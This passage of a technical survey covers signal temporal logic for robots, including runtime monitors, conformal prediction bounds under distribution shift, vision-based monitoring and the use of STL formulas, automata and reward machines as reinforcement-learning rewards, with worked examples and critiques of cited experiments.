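|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.7 | −3.5 to 0.5 | −3.5 to 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 to 0.3 | −2.5 to 0.5 | −2.5 to 0.3 |
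| 2 | −0.5 to 0.1 | −1.0 to 0.5 | −1.0 to 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.5 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

After steps 0, 1 and 2, the interval is −1.0 to 0.1. The interval contains zero, so the verdict is still undecided, but the run can no longer finish with a margin above 0.1. If the upper end were negative, a violation would be certain.

Deshmukh and colleagues state that these rules give the exact range of possible values. That is true here, but not if one quantity appears in the formula twice. Suppose the formula requires the clearance at the next step to be either at least 0.5 m or at most 1 m. Every possible clearance satisfies this with a margin of at least 0.25. The rules give an interval that starts at −0.5, because they treat the two predicates as if both could fail together. The computed interval still contains every possible value, so a monitor using it gives no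 false verdicts, though some come later than they could.

An early verdict also saves time in simulation, where no one is in danger. Deshmukh and colleagues used their intervals to stop simulations of car systems as soon as the outcome was certain. In most of their experiments, this saved 10–20% of the simulation time, which was typically several hours, and the monitor added less than 1%.

Like the definitions of safety and liveness, these verdicts allow for continuations that are physically impossible. Suppose a slower robot can move at most 0.4 m per step and is 1.5 m from its goal after step 2. It needs to cover another 1.0 m by step 4 but can manage only 0.8 m, so it will fail, yet its interval still extends above zero. Han and colleagues rule out such continuations with a model of the system's motion. Before the run, their method calculates the states from which success is still possible,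 and the monitor raises an alarm when the robot leaves them. They prove that the method gives no false alarms and misses no inevitable violation, even for formulas with nested temporal operators. The proof assumes an exact model without noise. The method also counts a run as feasible if some sequence of actions could still satisfy the formula, even if the policy would never choose those actions, so a robot heading straight for a person sets off no alarm until braking can no longer help.

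### Formulas about the past, and what monitoring costs

A monitor can avoid undecided verdicts by using formulas about the past. Past-time STL has past versions of the usual operators. "Historically" requires a condition to have held throughout a window that ends now or earlier, and "once" requires it to have held at some time in that window. Their values depend only on data the monitor has already recorded, so it can compute a final value immediately at each step.

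*RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a monitoring tool that can translate ordinary STL formulas into this form. The tool first calculates the formula horizon, the length of trajectory needed to decide the formula. Nested windows add up, so an "eventually" of 100 steps inside an "always" of 1,000 steps has a horizon of 1,100. The tool then moves the evaluation to the end of the horizon. For instance, "if there is a request now, a grant follows within five seconds" becomes "if there was a request exactly five seconds ago, there has been a grant since". The translation preserves the robustness value but delays it. If the tool translates the robot's formula, a violation at step 0 shows up only at step 4.

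At every step, the monitor needs the minimum or maximum over a window that has just moved. Searching the whole window each time is slow when the window contains thousands of values. Daniel Lemire's algorithm, the standard remedy, keeps a short list of candidates instead. To track the minimum, it deletes every earlier value that is at least as large as the new one, since none of them can be the minimum again. If the window covers three steps and the robot's safety margins are 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, the 0.3 replaces the 0.7 and is then replaced by the 0.1. The 0.4 and 0.6 join the list behind the 0.1, which remains the minimum until it drops out of the window. Each value enters and leaves the list only once, so the average work per step does not grow with the window.

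Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *MSTLO*, measured what this means in practice. Their tool offers delayed verdicts, delayed robustness values, early true-or-false verdicts and robustness intervals. They ran it on a laptop with 20,000 samples of a slowly changing wave and compared it with RTAMT. The times are in microseconds per sample:

| Formula | Delayed robustness | Early verdict | Robustness interval | RTAMT, delayed robustness |
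|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value within a range now | 0.156 | 0.163 | 0.171 | 3.10 |
| "Always" over 1,000 s containing "eventually" over 100 s | 0.287 | 0.268 | 469 | 4.76 |
| "Until" over 1,000 s | 4.39 | 1.12 | 2,730 | 218 |

Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap between the tools comes from the programming language, so the difference within their own tool is more informative. On the nested formula, an interval takes about 1,600 times as long to compute as a delayed value, because intervals often overlap and the monitor can then rarely discard a candidate. A controller that acts 100 times a second has 10,000 microseconds per step, so even the slowest entry fits, but a few such formulas would use up the whole step. Early true-or-false verdicts are much faster to compute and are enough if the only aim is to detect a violation as soon as it is certain. Yamaguchi and colleagues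 report that the slowest version of RTAMT takes about 500 microseconds per sample, so it is also fast enough for most robots.

Because each formula takes little computation to check, a developer can monitor the parts of a system as well as the whole. Yamaguchi and colleagues simulated a Toyota household robot with one formula for avoiding collisions and others for its perception, planning and control. They then tampered with the planner so that it produced bad waypoints and the robot hit a desk. The planner's formula failed before the collision formula did, which pointed to the planner as the cause. Some of these formulas used the true positions of objects, which a simulator can supply but a real robot has to estimate.

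A run can also get a positive score because nothing triggered the requirement, which is called vacuous satisfaction. In one RTAMT example, every request must lead to a grant within five time units, and a request counts only if its signal reaches 3. The signal peaks at 2, so no request occurs, and the run gets a robustness of +1. RTAMT can calculate a separate score that lets only the system's outputs vary. That score is infinite here, because no change to the grant signal could have caused a violation.

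### Predicting the final score

The robot's operator cannot use any of these methods to learn, after step 2, whether the robot will reach its goal. Predictive monitors estimate this from earlier runs. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) added a statistical guarantee to the estimate with conformal prediction, a general method for turning a predictor's past errors into an error bound. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure as follows.

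A developer trains a predictor, such as a recurrent neural network, to forecast the remaining states of a run from the states so far. The observed and forecast states together form a complete trajectory, whose robustness is the predicted score $\hat\rho$.

The developer then collects K further runs that played no part in the training. For each of these calibration runs, the program makes its prediction at the same step, waits for the real outcome ρ and records the over-estimate:

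$$R_i = \hat\rho_i - \rho_i$$

Next, it sorts the over-estimates from smallest to largest. If the allowed error rate is δ, it selects the one at position

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration runs and an allowed error of 5%, p is 100 × 0.95, so the program takes the 95th smallest over-estimate. Call it C.

During a new run, the monitor predicts the robot's final robustness and subtracts C. If the prediction after step 2 is 0.1 and C is 0.06, the lower bound is 0.04, so the monitor predicts that the run will satisfy the formula. If C were 0.15, the bound would be −0.05. The predictor's past errors would then be too large to rule out failure, but the monitor would not be predicting failure.

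The bound can be proved without knowledge of the policy or the predictor, provided that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new run's over-estimate is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the true score is at least the predicted score minus C. A poor predictor makes C large but does not invalidate the bound. With a 5% error rate, the bound requires at least 19 calibration runs, because with fewer the formula for p gives a position beyond the end of the list.

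The bound is therefore guaranteed to be correct with a probability of at least 95%, averaged over both the choice of calibration runs and the new run. This does not guarantee 95% reliability in a particular run, given what the robot has seen so far. Suppose a child runs in front of the robot in 4% of runs, and the predictor never foresees it. The monitor could wrongly give a positive bound in every one of those runs and still be correct 96% of the time.

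The guarantee means that at most 5% of all runs receive a positive bound and then end in a violation. It doesn't make positive reports 95% reliable. If only 50 runs in 1,000 receive a positive bound, all 50 could end in a violation without breaking the guarantee. Zhao and colleagues remark that a positive bound implies satisfaction with probability at least 1 − δ, but this is too strong when applied only to the runs that receive positive bounds.

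The guarantee also applies only to one chosen step. If a monitor predicts at every step, each prediction adds another chance of error, unless the developer calibrates on the worst error in each whole run.

A single bound on the total also does not show whether the robot is likely to miss its goal or to crowd someone. Zhao and colleagues partly address this with a second version that bounds each predicate at each future step and combines the bounds by the usual rules. This version can show which predicate is at risk of being violated.

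### When the calibration runs no longer fit

Exchangeability fails when new runs come from a different source. Retraining the policy or moving the robot from an empty laboratory to a crowded ward changes the trajectories. The old over-estimates are then a poor guide to the new ones, and the loss of coverage can go unnoticed because the monitor keeps producing bounds in the same way.

Acting on a monitor's warnings can also invalidate its calibration. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) pairs a learned controller with a monitor that calculates the worst robustness within a calibrated band around the predicted trajectory. If that value is negative, a safety override takes over, and a different controller produces the run from then on. Calibration runs without overrides show only how the learned controller behaves by itself, so the combined system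 needs its own calibration runs.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues proposed a version that tolerates a limited change in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023). It requires an upper limit, ε, on the distance between the distribution of the calibration runs and that of the new runs. One possible measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If this distance is at most ε, an over-estimate that was too large in 2% of calibration runs is too large in at most 2% + ε of new ones. The monitor can therefore keep its promise of 5% by aiming for a stricter error rate. Working through the formulas of Zhao and colleagues for this measure gives the position

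$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta+\varepsilon) \rceil$$

With 99 calibration runs and a 5% error rate, the method uses the 95th smallest over-estimate when there is no shift, the 97th when the shift is 0.02, and the 99th, which is the largest, when the shift is 0.04. For larger shifts, it gives no finite bound. More calibration runs raise this limit towards 0.05, but it always stays below 0.05.

A shift of 0.04 is small. If people cross the robot's path in 10% of laboratory runs and 20% of runs on the ward, the distance between the two sets of trajectories is at least 0.10. The requirement is somewhat milder than this suggests, because it concerns the shift in the predictor's errors, which can be smaller than the shift in the trajectories but never larger. Somebody still has to know the size of that shift, though, and Zhao and colleagues write that ε is often not exactly known beforehand. They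 treat it as a setting that makes the monitor more cautious.

The method was tested on a simulated F-16 aircraft that had to stay above 60 feet. Random noise added to the altitude had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration runs and 3.5 feet in the test runs. A network trained on 500 runs predicted the last five steps. Each of 50 repetitions used 2,000 runs for calibration and 100 for testing, and aimed for bounds that were correct 80% of the time. Only the robust version reached this target. With ε at 0.142, it had to use roughly the 94th percentile of the over-estimates to guarantee 80%, so even a slight increase in noise made the bounds noticeably more conservative. The experiment confirms that the mathematics works when the size of the shift is known, but it is little evidence about robots that move to a new building, where the size is unknown.

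Deployment data can replace an assumed limit. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of learning STL formulas from examples, and describes exchangeability as frequently violated in real settings. Its method estimates how much more or less likely each kind of trajectory is in deployment than in training, and weights the calibration runs accordingly. This requires some trajectories from deployment, and the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimated weights are.

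### Monitoring from images

The monitors described so far were given the distances they need. A robot with only a camera has to estimate them, so the formula is evaluated on a neural network's estimates. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) apply conformal prediction to these estimates. They use past-time formulas, which require no forecasting, so the only uncertainty comes from perception. They also aim to train one monitor that works for many formulas, since operators often change the rules.

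The rolling monitor, one of the two designs compared, estimates the current margin of every predicate at each step and stores the estimates. It then subtracts an allowance for error from each estimate and combines the results over time. For a rule such as "clear over the last 16 steps", the allowance has to cover the worst error at any of those steps, so it grows with the length of the window.

The semantic-basis monitor estimates the combined values directly. One of its outputs is the smallest front clearance over the last 16 steps, and another is the largest over the last four. With seven predicates, two temporal operators and five windows, it has 70 outputs, compared with the rolling monitor's seven. Learning 70 outputs is harder, but each needs only one allowance, whatever the length of its window. Hoxha and colleagues prove that, for formulas that join such outputs with "and" and "or",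 no smaller set of values would suffice under their conditions on how the values may be combined. If every output is off by at most some amount, the minimum or maximum of any of them is off by no more than that amount, so one calibration can cover all these formulas.

The first test of the two monitors used a simulated robot at a pedestrian crossing, seen from above in images of 64 × 64 pixels, with an allowed error of 10%. For a window of one step, the rolling monitor needed an allowance of 0.21 and the semantic-basis monitor needed 0.33. For 16 steps, the rolling monitor needed 2.25 and the semantic-basis monitor 0.56. The second test used recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Its inputs were also small overhead images, drawn from the vehicles' recorded positions rather than captured by cameras. In this test, the semantic-basis monitor needed the smaller allowance for every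 window.

The table gives the share of moments that each monitor certified as safe under two kinds of guarantee. The weaker guarantee applies to a random moment in a run, and the stronger one applies to all moments of the run together. The last two rules are among those the paper groups as safety-critical, under the symbols p_s and p_τ.

| Test and rule | Truly safe | Random moment, semantic-basis | Random moment, rolling | Whole run, semantic-basis | Whole run, rolling |
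|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, front clear for 16 steps | 100% | 87.4% | 60.0% | 36.5% | 36.2% |
| Waymo, front clear for 16 steps | 100% | 85.5% | 74.4% | 40.7% | 65.5% |
| Waymo, rule p_s for 4 steps | 96% | 85.0% | 71.9% | 52.0% | 46.1% |
| Waymo, rule p_τ for 4 steps | 62% | 32.6% | 16.3% | 4.3% | 3.0% |

Both monitors met their guarantee that at least 90% of bounds would be correct. Yet on rule p_s, the semantic-basis monitor certified 31.9% of the unsafe moments as safe, and the rolling monitor 10.4%. These errors hardly affect the average because only 4% of all moments were unsafe, but the error rate on unsafe moments is the relevant one for someone standing in front of the car. With the stronger guarantee, neither monitor certified any unsafe moment in these tests. On rule p_τ, however, they also certified very few of the safe ones, so an operator who treated every uncertified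 moment as an alarm would face alarms nearly all the time.

Calibrating the monitors also requires someone to record the true distances in about a thousand runs, and the images in those runs have to resemble the ones the monitor will later process. Hoxha and colleagues drew their Waymo calibration and test scenes at random from the same part of the dataset, so the scenes are exchangeable by design. Driving in a new city or in heavy snow would bring back the problem described in the previous section.

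### Learning a monitor from failures

A developer can also look for warning signs in the data the agent does have, instead of estimating the hidden distances. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) do this for self-driving cars in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*. In a simulator, they know the true distance between vehicles and can use an ordinary STL formula to label each run as safe or unsafe. They then cut off the last part of every run and keep only what the car's own sensors recorded. A search program tests STL formulas on these shortened recordings to find one that holds in the safe runs and fails in the unsafe ones. Such a formula gives a warning some steps before the violation.

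The developer can set this search to penalize missed violations more than false alarms, which matters because unsafe runs are rare. The program repeats the search several times and combines the resulting formulas by their robustness values, so a formula that holds by a wide margin can count for more than one that barely holds. Nesterini and colleagues report better accuracy than existing methods in two driving case studies. A person can also read a short formula and object to it, whereas an earlier method for the same problem learned decision trees with hundreds of nodes. But the learned formula is only a statistical approximation of the real requirement. It has no conformal guarantee and may miss kinds of failure that never occurred in the simulator.

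### Testing a policy from the outside

The same calculations can be used to judge a policy before it is deployed. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) imagine a regulator who can watch a robot but cannot inspect its software. The regulator writes STL rules, records a set of runs and calculates the robustness of each run for each rule. The results for each rule are then summarised by the average robustness, the worst robustness and the average robustness among the runs that failed. The last two distinguish a policy that often fails slightly from one that fails rarely but badly. The developer uses the results to change the training reward and trains the policy further.

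Sakano and colleagues tried this on a driver in the video game *Super Mario Kart* and on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. They judged the driver on 100 runs before and after the additional training, and made a similar comparison for the robot.

| Rule | Runs satisfying it, before | After | Worst score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% | −12 | −10 |
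| Game: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
| Game: do not accelerate in a sharp turn | 87% | 95% | −2.14 | −2.14 |
| Robot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% | −1.66 | −0.88 |
| Robot: move away from obstacles within 50 steps | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.22 |

The average gain is 39.5 percentage points. The paper's summary gives 43.8 because it counts the robot's gain on sharp turns as 53 points when it was 27. The success rate on the rule about returning to the track rose from 8% to 99%, but the one remaining failure was as bad as the earlier ones. One failure in 100 runs is also consistent with a true failure rate of about 5%, and Sakano and colleagues do not search for rare events.

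The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the regulator's feedback, because the original robot policy was under-trained and the new one had a few hundred more training episodes as well as a changed reward. A comparison with a policy trained equally long on the old reward would have separated the two effects. Sakano and colleagues also ran both policies on a physical TurtleBot3, where the new one followed a smoother path but turned more often than in simulation. In their summary, they report a 27% improvement in satisfying the smooth-navigation rule on the physical robot. That figure matches the gain in simulation, from 9% to 36%, and they give no satisfaction rates for the physical tests.

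## Using a formula as a training reward

Reinforcement learning algorithms expect a reward after every step. Q-learning, one of the simplest, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and corrects it after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and α sets the size of the correction. The method works because the total reward is a sum, which splits into the reward for one step and the total for the remaining steps. Robustness is computed from minima and maxima over the whole trajectory and does not split this way.

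In the running example, the robot gets its final score only at step 4, and the learner must then work out which earlier actions contributed to it. The best action can also depend on more than the robot's position. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that a robot with one step left should head straight for its goal, while one with many steps left has time for a detour.

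### Robustness paid at the end

The most direct solution is to give the agent no reward during the run and the formula's robustness as its reward at the end. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) did this in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, using truncated linear temporal logic, a language they designed for training robots. Its predicates are like those of STL, but its temporal operators need no time windows and apply to finite trajectories of any length. A user can therefore specify a task such as putting a beer in the fridge without setting a deadline for opening the door.

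Their first test used a simulated arm with three joints, whose hand had to reach a goal while avoiding two round obstacles. Write d_g for the distance to the goal, d₁ and d₂ for the distances to the obstacles' centres, and r₁ and r₂ for their radii. The formula is

$$\varphi = FG(d_g < 0.2) \;\wedge\; G(d_1 > r_1 \wedge d_2 > r_2)$$

and the usual rules turn it into the reward

$$\rho = \min\Big(\max_{t}\,\min_{t'\ge t}\big(0.2-d_g(t')\big),\;\; \min_t\,\min\big(d_1(t)-r_1,\;d_2(t)-r_2\big)\Big)$$

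Li and colleagues read the first clause as "reach the goal and stay there". On a finite trajectory, however, "eventually always" depends only on the last step, as does "always eventually". The first term of the reward therefore equals the margin at that step, so the hand gets no extra reward for arriving early and staying.

They compared this reward with two hand-made ones. The first gave 5 at the goal and −2 inside an obstacle, and the second was a weighted sum of distances, with weights chosen by grid search. On the first task, the weighted sum did about as well as robustness. On a harder task, with three goals to visit in a fixed order, robustness did considerably better, and the first hand-made reward produced no useful policy. They used four random seeds and scored every policy by robustness, which favours the policies trained on it.

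The physical test instead counted how often a Baxter robot succeeded in putting a slice of bread into a toaster. The formula required the gripper to reach the slot without ever hitting the table or the toaster, to stay closed until it got there, and to stay open afterwards. The toaster was absent during training, but the score fell when the gripper passed through the space where it would stand. After 80 rounds of ten runs, each about six seconds long, the policy trained on robustness succeeded in all ten trials. The policy trained on a hand-made reward failed to learn the task because it never learned when to open the gripper.

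Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%, but the difference from the other policy is too large to be luck. Part of the difference may come from tuning, since the researchers set the hand-made reward's weights manually and couldn't practically do a thorough search on the physical robot. They also had to rescale the gripper's margins by hand to match the others. Li and colleagues believed this was the first use of temporal logic in reinforcement learning with continuous states and actions. They regarded the minimum as an advantage because it directs learning at whichever part of the task is currently worst, though this also causes shadowing.

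One number per run gives a policy little information to learn from. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (Zheng, Vasile and colleagues, 2026) differentiates a smoothed robustness through the simulator, so that failed runs also provide a gradient for improving the policy. The method trains a population of policies and pushes similar ones apart to widen the search. On six tasks for drones and a robot arm, including hitting a ping-pong ball back to a target, it had the highest mean success rate on five. Policies trained only in simulation also worked on real hardware.

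With this reward, even a perfect learner would maximise the average robustness rather than the chance of satisfying the formula. Suppose a robot can reach a small target in every run with a margin of 0.1, or try for a large target that it reaches in 60% of runs with a margin of 0.5 and otherwise misses by 0.1. The large target has the higher average robustness, 0.26 against 0.1, so a perfect learner would choose it even though the robot then fails in 40% of runs. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) avoids maximising expected robustness for this reason.

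*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) offers a proof that the two aims coincide for "eventually" formulas under certain conditions, chiefly that states nearer to satisfying the formula, or deeper inside the satisfying region, tend to have higher robustness. The two-target example can meet those conditions even though the two aims differ in it, so the result does not hold in general. The proof varies the chance of success while holding fixed how deep successful runs go into the satisfying region, but choosing between two targets changes both.

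### Keeping recent history in the state

Aksaray and colleagues restrict the formulas so that they can give a reward at every step. Each formula must be a single outer "always" or "eventually" around an inner formula with a short horizon. The state stores just enough recent positions to evaluate the inner formula. For example, if a robot must visit regions A and B within every window of two steps, its state is its last three positions, and the inner formula has a robustness value r at every step.

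The outer operator is still a maximum or minimum over time, so they replace it with the log-sum-exp approximation from smoothing. Since the logarithm is an increasing function, they drop it, which leaves a sum that Q-learning can handle. At each step, the reward is

$$e^{\beta r}\ \text{ for "eventually"}, \qquad -e^{-\beta r}\ \text{ for "always"}$$

A second version replaces r with 1 if the inner formula holds and 0 if it does not, in order to maximise satisfaction probability.

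They tried both versions on a grid of 16 cells, where the robot had to keep visiting A and B and its moves sometimes went astray. After 2,000 training episodes, the policy trained on robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6% of 500 test runs, compared with 73.2% for the policy trained on the true-or-false reward. In the earlier study by Jones and colleagues, which used a similar task, the policy trained on robustness always satisfied the formula after 1,200 episodes, while the other never did. Both papers attribute the difference to robustness giving partial credit to a run that almost succeeds, whereas a true-or-false reward leaves the learner searching at random until it happens to succeed. These results are for a limited amount of training and don't show which reward has the better optimum.

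Dropping the logarithm is harmless for a single trajectory but not for an average over random ones. Under the true-or-false version of "eventually", every satisfying step adds to the reward. A policy with a 50% chance of three satisfying steps therefore scores higher than one that is certain of a single satisfying step, although it satisfies the formula half as often. Aksaray and colleagues state a bound on the satisfaction probability lost through the approximation. With β = 50 and a seven-step deadline, as in one of their tests, the bound is about 0.04, but the loss in this example is 0.5.

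The robustness version of "eventually" encourages gambling even more strongly. With β = 50, a one-in-a-million chance of a margin of 0.5 is worth more than a certain margin of 0.1. The "always" version, by contrast, penalizes rare, deep violations extremely heavily, which may be what a designer wants but isn't the stated objective.

The number of states also grows quickly. The grid has 16 cells, but 676 possible histories of three positions and about 479 million of ten. Li and colleagues objected in their 2017 paper on policy search that the approach scales poorly to large or continuous state spaces, which are usual in robotics.

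### Pairing the agent with an automaton

Most of that history is irrelevant to the formula, and the state of its automaton records the rest. In the product MDP, each state is a pair (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state. The state s changes with the same transition probabilities as in the original MDP, and q changes as the automaton reads each new label.

A reward machine is an automaton of this kind that also outputs a reward on its transitions. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses one with three states ("no key", "has key" and "door open") for an agent that must pick up a key and then open a door.

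Suppose that machine is used in a corridor of three cells, with the key at the left end, the door at the right end and the robot starting in the middle. The robot picks up the key when it enters the left cell. Entering the right cell with the key opens the door, gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The last column of the table gives the value of each state under the best policy, with a discount factor of 0.9.

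| Product state | After going left | After going right | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, no key (start) | Left cell, has key | Right cell, no key | Left | 0.81 |
| Left cell, has key | No change | Middle, has key | Right | 0.90 |
| Middle, has key | Left cell, has key | Door open, reward 1 | Right | 1.00 |
| Right cell, no key | Middle, no key | No change | Left | 0.73 |

The best action in the middle cell depends on whether the robot has the key. A deterministic policy based only on the cell always takes the same action there, so it never opens the door. Ordinary Q-learning can find the right policy in the product.

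For tasks that end, this construction can make the expected reward equal the probability of satisfying the formula, by giving a reward of 1 if the automaton accepts at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise, without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 20% chance of immediate success gives a higher expected discounted reward than certain success 20 steps later.

### Requirements with no last step

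A robot that must patrol forever has no final step at which to receive a reward. The traditional tool for such requirements is the deterministic Rabin automaton, which can represent every LTL formula. It has a list of pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues turned each pair into a reward function that penalizes transitions in B and rewards those in G.

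*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can miss the best policy. In its example, four cells form a square and a robot starts in one corner. The robot can rest or go. Going takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The robot must eventually stay forever in one of the two cells next to its starting corner, and must never enter the cell diagonally opposite that corner. Going once and then resting always succeeds.

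The automaton has one pair for each of the two permitted cells, and the learner has to use the reward from one of them. Suppose it uses the reward for the cell in its own row. If the robot lands in the other permitted cell, resting there never pays, so it sets off again and risks the forbidden cell. Its chance of success x satisfies

$$x = p + (1-p)^2 x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{1}{2-p}$$

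because it either arrives at once or goes to the wrong cell and back before trying again. With the other pair's reward, the chance is 1/(1 + p). At p = 0.5, both are two thirds, although a policy that always succeeds exists. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) cites later work by Hahn and colleagues for the view that translating Rabin acceptance into a reward is "difficult, if not impossible".

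A Büchi automaton has a single set of accepting transitions that a run must take infinitely often, so there are no pairs to choose between. But giving a reward of 1 for each accepting transition can favour a policy that takes them more frequently over one that is more likely to satisfy the condition. A policy that always takes one every ten steps satisfies the condition with certainty and averages 0.1 reward per step. A policy with a 0.5 probability of taking one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never taking any has an expected average of 0.5, even though it fails half the time.

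Deterministic Büchi automata also cannot express some LTL formulas, such as "eventually stay for good". Hahn and colleagues therefore use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which can express every LTL formula. These automata allow a choice early in the run but are deterministic by the time accepting transitions begin. In the product, the agent makes the choice as an extra action. The robot in the square can go once, see where it has landed, and then commit to staying in that cell, so a single automaton covers both permitted cells.

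Giving the reward only once solves the problem of frequency. At each accepting transition, the run ends with a reward of 1 with probability 1 − ζ; otherwise it continues. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions receives the reward with probability 1, however far apart they are. A run that takes k accepting transitions before failing receives it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. For k = 5, the probability of this undeserved reward is 41% at ζ = 0.9 but 5% at ζ = 0.99.

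Hahn and colleagues prove that, in a finite MDP, there is a threshold for ζ above which every policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, this holds for any ζ between 0 and 1. In tests on 21 models with at most 122 states each, Q-learning found the maximum satisfaction probabilities, which a model checker confirmed.

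In one of those models, the agent chooses between a path with many accepting transitions that ends in failure and a path with none until it reaches permanent success. In theory every ζ works here, but at low values the difference between the two paths was too small for Q-learning to detect after 20,000 episodes, and the resulting policy succeeded half the time. Raising ζ fixes this but makes the reward rarer. At ζ = 0.9999, a successful run takes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives the reward. The threshold for ζ also depends on the MDP's transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses a related class of Büchi automata for continuing tasks, which have no episodes.

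### Reward machines that use STL

Finite automata have no clocks, so they do not directly handle STL's thresholds and deadlines. Two papers from 2026 combine STL with reward machines in different ways.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues write the machine by hand and use STL formulas to trigger its transitions. A transition occurs when the lower end of a runtime monitor's robustness interval rises above a threshold or the upper end falls below a threshold. They recommend short windows for these formulas because the interval for a long window gives little information until late in the episode.

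They tested the key-and-door machine in square rooms 6 to 12 cells wide, training five agents with it and five without it at each size. All 35 agents with the machine learned the task. Average rewards suggest that 21 of the 35 agents without it also did, including all five at width 7 but only one each at widths 6 and 12. The agents without the machine received a reward only for opening the door, while those with it also observed its state and received rewards on its transitions. STL contributes little here, because a plain true-or-false label for "has key" would have triggered the same transition.

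STL matters more in their second test, where a cart balancing a pole has to visit region A on the left and then region B on the right. The reward per step is 1 at first, 2 once the cart has reached A, and 10 while it is in B. Some policies stayed on the left and kept collecting the reward of 2. The researchers added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart remains on the left for 300 consecutive steps, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200. This rule can't end an episode before step 400 of 500, but with it all ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some of the runs without it had stalled at around 800. In a third test, on a simulated highway, changing one of the machine's reward values changed how often the car kept to the right lane. A designer using this method still has to choose such values, as with any hand-made reward.

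Bozkurt and colleagues derive the machine from the STL formula automatically. Suppose the agent must return to a central region within 30 steps of visiting a target. Each visit creates an obligation with its own deadline, and the machine starts a clock for it. The agent's state includes the list of running clocks, which is usually far shorter than its full history. The construction uses an intermediate timed automaton that can split into copies, one for each obligation, all of which must accept. The copies share a total weight of 1, and the reward at each step is a small amount r times the weight in accepting states. Predicates near their thresholds count as partly true, as if measured with noise, so larger margins give more reward.

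They prove that a policy whose expected total reward is 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with certainty. This premise is hard to meet because, by their own argument, a run collects 1 only if it earns the full r at every step, which is impossible in a task that takes time to complete. With r = 0.1, as in their worked example, a run that spends its first 100 steps outside accepting states can collect at most 0.37, even though the theory applies only a light discount to those steps.

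Below the maximum, a higher reward does not always mean a higher satisfaction probability. A policy that always meets one of two equally weighted obligations can receive more reward than a policy that meets both in 40% of runs and neither in the rest, even though only the second policy ever satisfies the formula. The machine also has a limited number of clocks (50 in the experiments) and treats any further obligation as failed.

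The experiments covered five simulated systems, from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. The first formula required the agent to visit a target on the right and then one on the left without leaving a safe range. The second added the 30-step deadline for returning to the centre after each visit. The competing policies received robustness as a reward at every step. For memory, they had either the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values or a recurrent network. On the first formula, agents with the reward machine had higher satisfaction rates on every system except one robot arm, where the competing policies were competitive. With the deadline added, the competing policies performed much worse, while agents with the reward machine still reached optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates.

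The published learning curves are filtered to keep recent maxima, which makes every method look better than it was. The two groups differed in memory and reward, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed. A variant with true-or-false predicates satisfied the formulas about as often but with smaller margins, which suggests that the automaton's memory and acceptance matter more to satisfaction than the graded predicates do.

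### Shaping

Rewards based on acceptance can be so rare that a learner never encounters one. Shaping adds extra rewards along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one kind of shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, a result that Zheng and colleagues describe as the foundation of the subject. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and each step from s to s′ then earns an additional

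$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run of T steps, the discounted terms cancel in pairs, leaving

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

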